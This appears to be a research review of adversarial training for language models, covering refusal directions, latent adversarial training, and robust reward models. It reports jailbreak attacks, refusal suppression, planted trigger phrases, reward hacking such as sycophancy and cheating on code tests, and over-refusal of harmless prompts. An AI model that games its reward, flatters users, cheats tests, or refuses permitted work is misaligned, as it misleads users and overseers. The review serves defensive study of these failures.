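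Adversarial fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse requests because of their grammatical form, which no reader would rely on to judge whether a request is dangerous. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands. A model trained with an earlier method, on GCG's text attacks, refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused commands to give bomb-making instructions but answered the same requests phrased as polite questions. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed this tendency in their own models, though most of those models still answered nearly all harmless commands.

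Later work has mostly tried to explain or improve the protection. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove that training a simplified linear transformer with larger embedding perturbations lowers a bound on its error under input attacks. But their theory treats inputs as continuous, while real words are isolated points. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes other successors, including MixAT, which combines perturbed vectors with attacks on the text itself.

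There is little evidence about what adversarial fine-tuning does inside a generative model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared activations for harmful and harmless requests in a version of Llama 2 7B trained with perturbed word vectors. A single direction accounted for 44% of the variation in the differences, compared with 49% in the original model, so the structure had changed fairly little. This result concerns refusal, and no one seems to have repeated the grammar tests on such models. The results from BERT may not carry over, because Xhonneux and colleagues limit the perturbation of each word separately. In the example with four equally informative words, the penalty is then 4 whether the model relies on one word or all of them, so training does not favor spreading the influence across words.

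### Brain and reading data

Grammar tests compare a model with linguists' written rules. Comparing it with recordings of people reading or listening would be more direct, but no published study seems to have done this for adversarially trained text models. The nearest result is from *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026), which reports that brain scans of people looking at photographs map more accurately onto the embeddings of FARE and TeCoA encoders than onto those of standard CLIP.

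*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) fine-tunes language models so that their activations predict brain responses less well, then compares their linguistic competence with that of models tuned to preserve that prediction. Researchers could use the same brain measure to test whether an adversarially fine-tuned text model matches people better than a standard fine-tuned one. Reading times would be an easier test. People tend to slow down at words they don't expect, so researchers could compare how well each model's word probabilities predict the slowing. Either comparison should include the original BERT, because the adversarially fine-tuned model could score higher than the standard one simply by losing less of its match to people during fine-tuning.

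## Latent adversarial training and the representation of refusal

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's hidden activations, which already combine information from several words. It might therefore change a language model's concepts more directly than training on perturbed word vectors does. Most of the evidence is about how chat models refuse harmful requests.

### Attacking the hidden layers

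Split a model into two parts, so that $f$ turns a text into activations at some layer and $g$ turns those activations into an output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use the objective

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

This is the usual formula for adversarial training, except that the attacker changes the activations and the label $y$ is a good reply. This form is untargeted because the attacker only has to make the good reply less likely, whatever the model would write instead.

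Casper and colleagues want to fix failures that nobody has found an input for, rather than stop an attacker who can reach the activations. There are too many possible texts to search, but a model's hidden layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form, so a small change to the activations may trigger a failure that is hard to trigger with words. Because these changes act on the model's representations of concepts, there is also reason to expect training against them to affect those concepts. If a direction in a hidden layer represents "this request is dangerous", an attacker can shift the activations along it directly, and training has to preserve the model's behaviour despite the shift.

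One weakness of the argument is that many of the activations an attacker can reach correspond to no text. Casper and colleagues keep the perturbed values within the range seen in the current batch, but this doesn't guarantee that any text could produce them. Another weakness is that the argument from abstraction seems to favour deeper layers, but Casper and colleagues found that relatively early layers worked best in transformers, and chose layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 7B.

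For text, latent adversarial training had modest gains over embedding-space training. In a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, it improved the combined measure of accuracy and robustness by about 1% more than embedding-space training did. In Llama 2 7B, it was at least as good at making the model forget undesirable text. But which method better removed trigger phrases planted in the model depended on the dataset, and some settings of both methods entrenched the triggers.

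Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted form for language models. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a harmless reply $y$ (here a refusal) and a harmful reply $\tilde y$. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes the objective in one line:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

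Suppose that the loss is 0.2 for the refusal and 5 for the harmful reply, and that an attacker can either make the model write gibberish, which raises both losses to 6, or make it comply, which swaps the two losses. An untargeted attacker maximizes the loss on the refusal, so it chooses gibberish, which gives 6 instead of 5. A targeted attacker maximizes the refusal loss minus the harmful-reply loss, so it chooses compliance, which gives 4.8 instead of 0. Targeted training should therefore have a stronger effect on whatever separates refusing from complying.

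Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers spread through the network, only at the prompt positions. GCG's success rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 19.7% to 3.9% with ordinary refusal training, and to 0.9% when latent and embedding-space adversarial training were added. Untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some attacks and much worse against others.

### A direction for refusal

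To find out how a model represents refusal, researchers compare its activations $h$ for harmful and harmless requests at one layer and one position in the text. The simplest summary is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\text{harmful}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\text{harmless}_i)$$

*Minionese* (2026) recounts the main 2024 finding that refusal lies largely along a single direction of this kind. Strengthening that direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and a model without it tends to answer harmful ones. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and adding more helped little.

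Wang and colleagues found several distinct directions that worked about equally well, so the refusal direction is not unique. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cone-shaped regions with up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. The result also depends on the reason for refusing. In general contexts, such as declining a physics question because of an instruction to refuse everything, Wang and colleagues found that even five directions did not control refusal reliably. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, with a shared core.

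### Two components in Llama 2

Abbas and colleagues asked how latent training changes this representation. They compared the original Llama 2 7B chat model with two versions trained further, one on perturbed word vectors and one on perturbed activations at layer 4. For the latent version, they used the untargeted method and code of Casper and colleagues. They then took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and, in each pair, subtracted the activations for the harmless request from those for the harmful one, which gave 100 difference vectors for each model.

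They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length, then the best direction at right angles to that one, and so on. Suppose a layer has only two activations and four pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their total squared length is 40. The horizontal direction accounts for 4 × 9 = 36 of this, or 90%, and the vertical direction for the other 10%. If all four differences were (3, 0), the horizontal direction would account for 100%.

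| Version of Llama 2 7B | First component | Second component | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Perturbed word vectors | 44% | 5% | 49% |
| Perturbed activations | 54% | 20% | 74% |

The perturbations concentrated the representation of refusal, although Abbas and colleagues had expected them to scatter it. The representation was also clearly easier to disable by altering the model's internal activations than it was in the embedding-space version, but the difference from the original model could be due to chance.

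Most of the increase is in the second component, whose meaning is unclear. Wang and colleagues note that singular value decomposition, unlike principal component analysis, doesn't require subtracting the average first. In the example, subtracting the average (3, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which raises the share of the differences explained by the vertical direction from 10% to 100%. Without this subtraction, the first component tends to reflect what the pairs have in common, and later components reflect how the pairs differ from one another. Abbas and colleagues don't mention subtracting the average. If they didn't subtract it, the rise from 5% to 20% may mostly concern differences among the pairs, which may be unrelated to refusal.

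The percentages are also relative. If the differences in the example shrank to (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), the horizontal share would rise from 90% to 97% even though the horizontal components stayed the same. Latent training could therefore make refusal look more compact by suppressing other variation, which is roughly what the manifold account predicts for layers after the perturbation.

The experiment covers one model, apparently with one training run for each method. The embedding-space version is a useful control, but the experiment lacks a version with the same further training and either no perturbations or random ones, which Casper and colleagues had used as a control in their own experiments.

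### More compact but harder to separate

Abbas and colleagues also plotted the activations themselves at four layers, along the two directions in which they varied most. Latent training seemed to make harmful and harmless requests overlap more. The researchers took this overlap as a sign of a more complex encoding that a single direction can't easily capture. But they also concluded from the singular values that a single direction captures refusal better after latent training.

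Both observations can be true, because concentrated differences don't require separate groups. Consider two pairs of requests:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (0, 1) | (10, 0) | (−10, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (10, 1) | (0, 0) | (10, 1) |

The horizontal direction accounts for 200 of the total squared length of 202, or 99%. But it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since each group has one request at 0 and one at 10. Only the vertical direction separates the groups, and it accounts for 1%. The representation is extremely compact by this measure, but a plot dominated by the horizontal direction would show the two groups overlapping.

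Llama 2 can't be as extreme as this, because its average difference does affect refusal. But part of the concentration could have the same cause, especially in the second component. The plots are also limited because they show only the two most variable directions, and groups that overlap in those may be far apart in another. A classifier trained on the full activations and tested on new requests would show whether latent adversarial training makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart.

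### What else the requests differ in

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a collection of dangerous instructions such as writing a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks such as giving three tips for staying healthy. The two sets also differ in subject, length and technical vocabulary, and any of those differences could contribute to the components.

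*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a "harm direction" from average differences at the end of each instruction. In two pretraining runs, a request's position along this direction depended largely on the instruction's final token, such as a word or punctuation mark. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) notes that a difference of averages ignores how much requests with the same label vary in length, wording and style. It therefore uses linear discriminant analysis, which gives less weight to directions in which requests with the same label differ a lot. This method still can't remove a difference in style that always accompanies harmfulness.

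Harmfulness is also hard to separate from refusal in these data, because safety-trained models refuse almost every AdvBench request. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tried to separate the two by adding more examples from AdvBench and a similar collection, but 14 of 15 models still refused at least 95% of the harmful examples. A direction computed from such data could represent either the harmfulness of the request or the model's upcoming refusal.

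The distinction between harmfulness and refusal matters for human alignment because representing harmfulness would be a judgement about the request, while representing refusal would only be a plan for the reply. *Minionese* describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. When an attack suppressed the refusal, the model could still represent the request as harmful. Abbas and colleagues measured activations at the last position of the prompt and acknowledge that they don't know exactly what their directions mean.

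### Compactness under other kinds of training

A better-controlled experiment also links adversarial training to compact representations, though not to refusal. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens in the same order, some normally and others with perturbed word vectors. The main test was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Both kinds of model chose correctly more than 99% of the time.

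Elimadi then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations at one layer. During the naming task, 1,196 features were active in the robust model, compared with 1,612 in the standard one. The autoencoders also reconstructed the robust model's activations slightly more accurately than the standard model's. These results fit the superposition account's prediction that adversarial training reduces the number of overlapping features.

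A simpler representation didn't always mean a simpler computation. Elimadi searched for the smallest set of connections that would reproduce a given share of the model's behaviour on the naming task:

| Share of behaviour reproduced | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust models and with a second training corpus. But adversarial training lowered the model's score from 0.67 to 0.44 on another task, which requires choosing a year later than a given one. The model may therefore have lost some useful features along with the unnecessary ones.

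In Llama 2, by contrast, perturbing word vectors made the refusal differences slightly less concentrated. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns all the features active in a task rather than the contrast between two sets of requests. Whether a representation counts as "more compact" therefore depends on what one measures.

Other methods target the refusal representation more deliberately. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* that many different attacks work by suppressing the same refusal feature, so they train models to refuse even when it is missing. This would probably spread refusal over more directions, the opposite of what Abbas and colleagues found.

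*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that earlier latent training is too narrow because each attack aims at one harmful reply. Its attacker searches for several perturbations at once and makes their effects differ by maximising the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Two effects of (3, 0) and (3, 0) have a nuclear norm of about 4.2, while (3, 0) and (0, 3) have a nuclear norm of 6, so the objective favours covering two directions. Comparing the singular values before and after this training would show whether varying the attacks affects how compact the representation of refusal becomes.

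The training method could also matter. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) freezes the model and trains only a low-rank correction to the activations at one layer. Such a correction can act in only a few directions, so a compact change at that layer would partly result from the design.

### Is a compact concept a human one?

People can judge very different requests, such as a plan for fraud and a threat of violence, to be harmful for much the same reason. A model that represents such requests along one direction might have formed a similar general concept, which would be closer to human judgement than a collection of unrelated rules about particular words.

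A direction can be compact regardless of what it represents. For example, it could perfectly separate commands from polite questions, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that adversarial training can teach a model to refuse based on this difference in phrasing. People also distinguish between kinds of harm, such as threats and fraud, and may consider the purpose of a request. A representation that kept these distinctions would be less compact but could be more human-like.

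A compact representation doesn't require latent adversarial training either. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained separate classifiers to detect different kinds of harm from a language model's activations. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the classifiers' weights. These percentages aren't comparable with those for Llama 2 because they describe classifiers' weights rather than differences between requests.

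A direct test would use requests in which harmfulness, subject and phrasing vary independently. Researchers would ask people to rate how harmful each request is, then check whether its position along the model's direction follows the ratings. If the match were closer than in a model given the same further training without perturbations, latent adversarial training would have made the model's concept of harmfulness more human-like.

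The closest existing evidence concerns behaviour, and it is unfavourable. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth et al., 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on harmless prompts that look toxic. The original model refused 53% of them, and targeted latent training on harmful requests raised this to 99%. The trained model was much harder to attack, but on these prompts it had almost stopped distinguishing harmful requests from ones that only look harmful.

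The training examples seem to matter as much as the perturbations. Merzouk and colleagues also applied latent training to 66 personality statements, teaching the model, for example, to disagree with "I insult people" even when its activations were perturbed. Attacks then almost never succeeded, yet the model refused only 66% of the harmless prompts. After training with an earlier version of the method, described in *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), the model refused 97.3% of such prompts, compared with 99.6% after standard latent training. Le and colleagues also reversed the answers, training the model to agree with the undesirable statements. One kind of attack on Llama 3 then succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% for the original model and 6% after training on the correct answers.

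Results conflict on how latent adversarial training affects responses to harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Llama 2 complied with 96% of benign requests after the training, down from 98%. Le and colleagues report that Llama 2's score on a set of harmless prompts fell from 0.78 to 0.13, and that its conversation quality dropped sharply. The two papers used different prompts, and the trained models may have differed too. Sheshadri and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, so an incoherent reply would have counted as compliance.

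## Adversarially trained reward models and agreement with human preferences

Reward models can be compared directly with people, because their only task is to predict which of two responses people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Adversarial training seems to barely change how often a reward model agrees with people on ordinary responses. It helps more once a language model has learned to write whatever scores highly, although most of the evidence for this comes from automatic judges.

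### Fitting scores to preferences

A reward model $R$ gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. The usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that people prefer the first response. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the prediction is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the prediction is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training on these pairs puts little direct constraint on the scores of text unlike anything in the data.

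### Why training a policy is an attack

The language model in training is called the policy, $\pi$. It starts as a copy of an initial model $\pi_0$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term penalises the policy for drifting from the initial model. *CriticHack* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, uses the known solution to this problem:

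$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that the initial model answers with an empty apology once in 1,000 responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores the apology one point above all other responses, which score the same. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy apologises 0.27% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the apology's weight grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the policy apologises 96% of the time. An error that affects one in 1,000 of the initial model's responses would barely change the reward model's test results, but it can determine most of the policy's responses.

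This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without writing responses that people would like better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which a reward model had come to give higher scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed.

The policy has the attacker's role in adversarial training, but it writes a new response instead of slightly changing an existing input. The drift penalty limits how far the policy's behavior can move from the initial model's. Because a new response doesn't inherit a label the way a slightly altered photograph does, someone has to judge how good it is.

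### Ordinary and optimised agreement

A reward model may agree with people on ordinary responses, such as held-out pairs from the data they labelled, but not on responses from a policy that has trained against its score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise notes that a good fit to existing labels doesn't guarantee reliability in the regions that optimisation pushes the policy towards.

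A reward model can agree with human preferences well and still fail badly when a policy is trained against it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a reward model agreed with people about summaries nearly as often as they agreed with one another, which was only 66.9% of the time. Training a policy against an earlier version of the reward model first improved the summaries, then made them worse, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

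*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap. Differences between the reward model's scores predicted people's choices well on held-out pairs. But when crowdworkers compared versions of a policy from different points in training, its improvement did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues also trained two reward models, each on half of their data, and then trained a policy against one of them. Both models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples, but after that the model used in training gave higher scores.

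Attacks can mislead reward models far more when the text doesn't have to resemble ordinary language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that the top-ranked reward model on the benchmark RewardBench 2 gave optimised gibberish an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers and −3.4 for random gibberish.

### Adv-RM

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced Adv-RM, which trains a policy specifically to find a reward model's mistakes. Since asking people about every response would be expensive, a second reward model stands in for them. The attacking policy maximises

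$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

where $R_1$ is the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is the second one, and $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the initial model's responses. A response that falls below the threshold gets a large penalty.

Bukharin and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. A response that scores 1.5 with the first model and 1.4 with the second earns the attacker −12.5, while one that scores 0.5 with the first and −1 with the second earns 10.5. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the first model rates slightly above average and the second rates very badly.

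Disagreement between the models is informative only when it is large. Bukharin and colleagues tested this using a still larger reward model, which they call the gold model, in place of human judgement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this set-up comes from Gao and colleagues and allows researchers to measure reward hacking without asking people. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's responses.

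The rest of the method has four steps:

1. Keep the attacker's responses that pass the threshold and on which the models disagree much more than usual.
2. Pair each one, as the rejected response, with an ordinary response that the first model scores above average.
3. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human preferences and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. Attack the new model and repeat.

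After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. In the experiments with a gold model, policies trained on the robust reward model showed little reward hacking. Their best gold score was only slightly higher than with ordinary training, so the main benefit was that the score didn't fall later. With real human preference data, policies kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacker's responses were too alike.

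Agreement on ordinary responses barely changed. Accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of preference pairs, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, with a gain of 2.9 points on difficult conversations and a loss of 1.1 points on easier ones. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to keep, so a difference of 0.7 points means little.

#### Errors that both models share

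If both reward models make the same mistake, they don't disagree and Adv-RM misses it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested how much this matters for three kinds of reward hacking: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees (sycophancy), writing needlessly long summaries, and cheating on the tests for a programming task. The table gives their results for policies based on Llama 3.1 8B. In the last column, the reward model has trained on responses from a different attacker, which Beigi and colleagues built.

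| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary reward model | Adv-RM | Beigi and colleagues' attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% |
| Summary length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 |
| Cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

Adv-RM prevented about 40% to 70% of each increase. Beigi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to make Adv-RM perform as well as it could, but their explanation is plausible. Two reward models trained on the same preferences will probably both learn that people like longer or more agreeable answers.

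Sycophancy is also an awkward test of agreement with people, because if people prefer answers that flatter them, a reward model that scores flattery highly is predicting their preferences correctly. In a related example from Bai and colleagues, their reward models scored a polished but subtly wrong account of how American presidential elections work much higher than an honest admission of ignorance, and a hurried reader might also have preferred the wrong account.

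### Training on edited responses

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) use attacks closer to those used on text classifiers. They treat search engines and reward models as the same kind of system because both score and rank texts. The attacker edits a response that people rejected, and succeeds if the reward model then scores it higher than the response people chose.

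They compared five kinds of training, each added to the ordinary preference loss:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- HotFlip edits use the gradient to choose which tokens to replace.
- Perturbed word vectors apply a single gradient step to the text's embeddings.
- Inserted sentences add an irrelevant sentence to the response.
- Paraphrases reword the response, and training pulls the two scores together.

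For simple edits, HotFlip edits and inserted sentences, the extra loss is a penalty that applies only when the altered response $\tilde y$ scores higher than the original:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; R(x,\tilde y) - R(x,y)\big)^2$$

If an answer scores 1.0 and a version with a typo scores 1.5, the penalty is $0.25w$. If the typo lowers the score to 0.8, there is no penalty. Penalizing only score increases fits human judgement better than requiring equal scores, since a typo can make an answer slightly worse but rarely makes it better.

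The table shows results for reward models with 3 billion parameters. The attacker could make up to 512 rounds of edits and test 256 candidates in each. For sentence insertion, the criterion is instead whether an irrelevant sentence raises the score of a response that people chose. Accuracy is the average over RewardBench 2 and PPE, a set of human preferences.

| Training | Simple edits succeed | HotFlip succeeds | Language-model swaps succeed | Inserted sentence raises score | Accuracy |
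|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| HotFlip edits | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Perturbed word vectors | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| All but paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

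Training on one type of attack mostly protected against similar attacks. Training on simple edits gave some protection against HotFlip edits, and vice versa, but neither helped much against inserted sentences. Perturbing word vectors during training helped little. In weaker and stronger versions of that training, inserted sentences raised the score more often than they did with the ordinary model (about 4% of the time). Training on inserted sentences carried over better to other attacks, protecting against simple edits more than perturbing word vectors did.

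No training method stopped attacks that swap in words a language model proposes to fit the context. Some of the successful attacks may not show mistakes by the reward model. In one example, 195 swaps turned the end of a harmful guide partly into a statement that such content is illegal and can't be allowed. The guide's earlier steps remained, but a person might well rate the new version higher. Tamber and colleagues assume that an edited response is still the worse one, and they report no check with human readers. The word-level attacks on film reviews had the same problem.

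#### Accuracy hardly moves, but policies improve

Accuracy on PPE, the part of the average that is purely about human preferences, was 61.3% for the ordinary 3B model and 60.7% for the one with combined training. For 8B models, combined training raised accuracy from 63.4% to 64.2% at medium strength and to 63.9% at high strength. These differences are small and inconsistent. By contrast, adversarial training made CLIP's image encoders agree with people several percentage points more often about which unaltered pictures were similar.

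Tamber and colleagues then used the 8B reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B, and had Gemini 3 Flash compare the resulting policies on 1,774 prompts. With the weaker drift penalty, the policy trained with the high-strength robust reward model won 46.5% of comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary one, tied 11.0% and lost 42.5%. With the stronger penalty, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%. The advantage is statistically significant but modest. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the robust reward model won 52% of comparisons under the weaker penalty and 54% under the stronger one.

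Better accuracy on ordinary responses probably doesn't explain this. The high-strength model averaged 67.1% on the two benchmarks, almost the same as the ordinary model's 66.9%. The medium-strength model was more accurate, at 67.8%, but its policies were no better than those of the high-strength model.

Policies trained on the robust reward models also drifted less from the initial model, but the results for the ordinary reward model are evidence against this being the only reason they did better. Doubling the ordinary model's drift penalty made its policy slightly worse against the original Llama, lowering the average judgement from 0.29 to 0.21 on a scale from −2 to 2. This also means that the policy had probably not reached the point where further optimisation does harm. The experiment is therefore better evidence that robust reward models give useful guidance than that they prevent severe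 reward hacking.

High accuracy doesn't make a reward model robust either. Tamber and colleagues attacked three reward models of different sizes trained on 26 million preference pairs. The middle one, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the hardest to fool, and inserted sentences fooled the largest model most often.

### Paraphrases and irrelevant cues

Some researchers try to make reward models ignore specific features that shouldn't affect a preference. Tamber and colleagues describe two such methods from 2025. reWordBench recommends training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. RRM adds training pairs in which the rejected response was written for another prompt. Such a response doesn't answer the question, even if it is long, fluent and well formatted, so the reward model has to learn that these qualities aren't enough.

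Both methods are attractive routes to human alignment because they start from a judgement that most people would share. But in Tamber and colleagues' experiments, consistency across paraphrases gave little protection and accuracy fell slightly, as the table shows. A paraphrase is a typical rewording, whereas an attacker looks for the rare wording that raises the score most.

Unrelated responses worked better. Bukharin and colleagues found RRM to be a strong competitor to Adv-RM in RLHF, although training was much more stable with Adv-RM. They suggest using the two together.

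Robustness to wrong labels, a different property, can raise ordinary agreement much more. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trained two reward models side by side, each selecting the preference pairs the other learned from, which filtered out pairs that seemed unreliable. Accuracy on held-out human preferences rose from 68.1% to 72.4% without training on adversarial examples. Ordinary agreement can therefore still improve, but adversarial examples don't seem to help much.

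### What people judged

People judged Adv-RM's attacks but not the policies trained on its reward models. Four annotators compared about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each response. An attack counted as successful if the reward model gave the adversarial response the higher score but the judge preferred the other one. Two language models judged a larger sample in the same way.

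| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The attacks find real disagreements between the reward models and people. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70B model gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model gave them to text without punctuation.

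But Llama 405B missed most of the failures that people saw in the 70B model. When the attack replaced words with synonyms, DeepSeek-R1 overcounted, judging 56% of attacks on the Skywork model successful, compared with 20% for people. Bukharin and colleagues used both language models, along with the 70B reward model, to judge the policies trained on real preference data. Tamber and colleagues also used a language model as a judge. A policy could have learned to score well with the judge as well as the reward model, so the improvement in optimised agreement needs to be checked against human judgments.

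Bai and colleagues did use human ratings, in an experiment that resembles adversarial training. They trained a policy, asked crowdworkers to compare its responses, and added these comparisons to the data for the next reward model. In a controlled test, they trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of ordinary responses. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, split evenly among ordinary responses, responses that an earlier reward model had scored highest among several, and responses from trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

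In Bai and colleagues' study, people labeled responses optimized for a reward model's score, and the new reward model learned from their judgments. Adv-RM can learn only from another reward model's scores of such responses. But Bai and colleagues' policies were meant to write good responses, not to expose the reward model's errors, and the mixed data contained better responses overall. Those better responses, rather than the correction of errors in the reward model, could explain the preference for the second policy.

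### Changed representations or patched errors

None of these studies compared the activations of robust and ordinary reward models, so the evidence about their representations is indirect. Much of it suggests that the training only patched specific weaknesses. Training against one type of edit gave little protection against others, and Adv-RM left a good deal of sycophancy and cheating in place. Adv-RM's attack failed after two rounds, but the model had trained on responses from that same attack, so the result doesn't show whether the training did more than patch.

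Tamber and colleagues' experiment suggests that the reward models learned more than a list of errors. They had trained on typos, token swaps and irrelevant sentences, yet they guided RLHF policies, which write whole responses, better than reward models trained without the extra losses. Memorising errors wouldn't obviously have that effect. However, the extra losses could also have made the scores smoother in general, without giving the models a more human-like representation of a good response.

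Ordinary reward models may already represent more than their scores show. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 good responses and 500 that exploited a reward model's mistakes. All had high scores, averaging 0.91 for the good responses and 0.89 for the exploits. They had trained a small network, the auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's activations just before the final score. It gave the good responses an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine, and the exploits 0.21. When they used the auditor to lower the reward for suspected exploits, the sycophancy of the Llama 3.1 policy fell to 36.4%, close to its level before RLHF.

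The auditor's success means that a robust reward model could improve merely by using information already in its activations. It doesn't mean that the reward model itself treated exploits as a category, because the auditor had training examples of them. To find out whether adversarial training adds anything, researchers could freeze an ordinary and a robust reward model and train a new scoring layer on each, using the same human comparisons of optimised responses. If the two then agreed with people equally often on a new kind of exploit, adversarial training would mainly have changed how the model turns its activations into a score.
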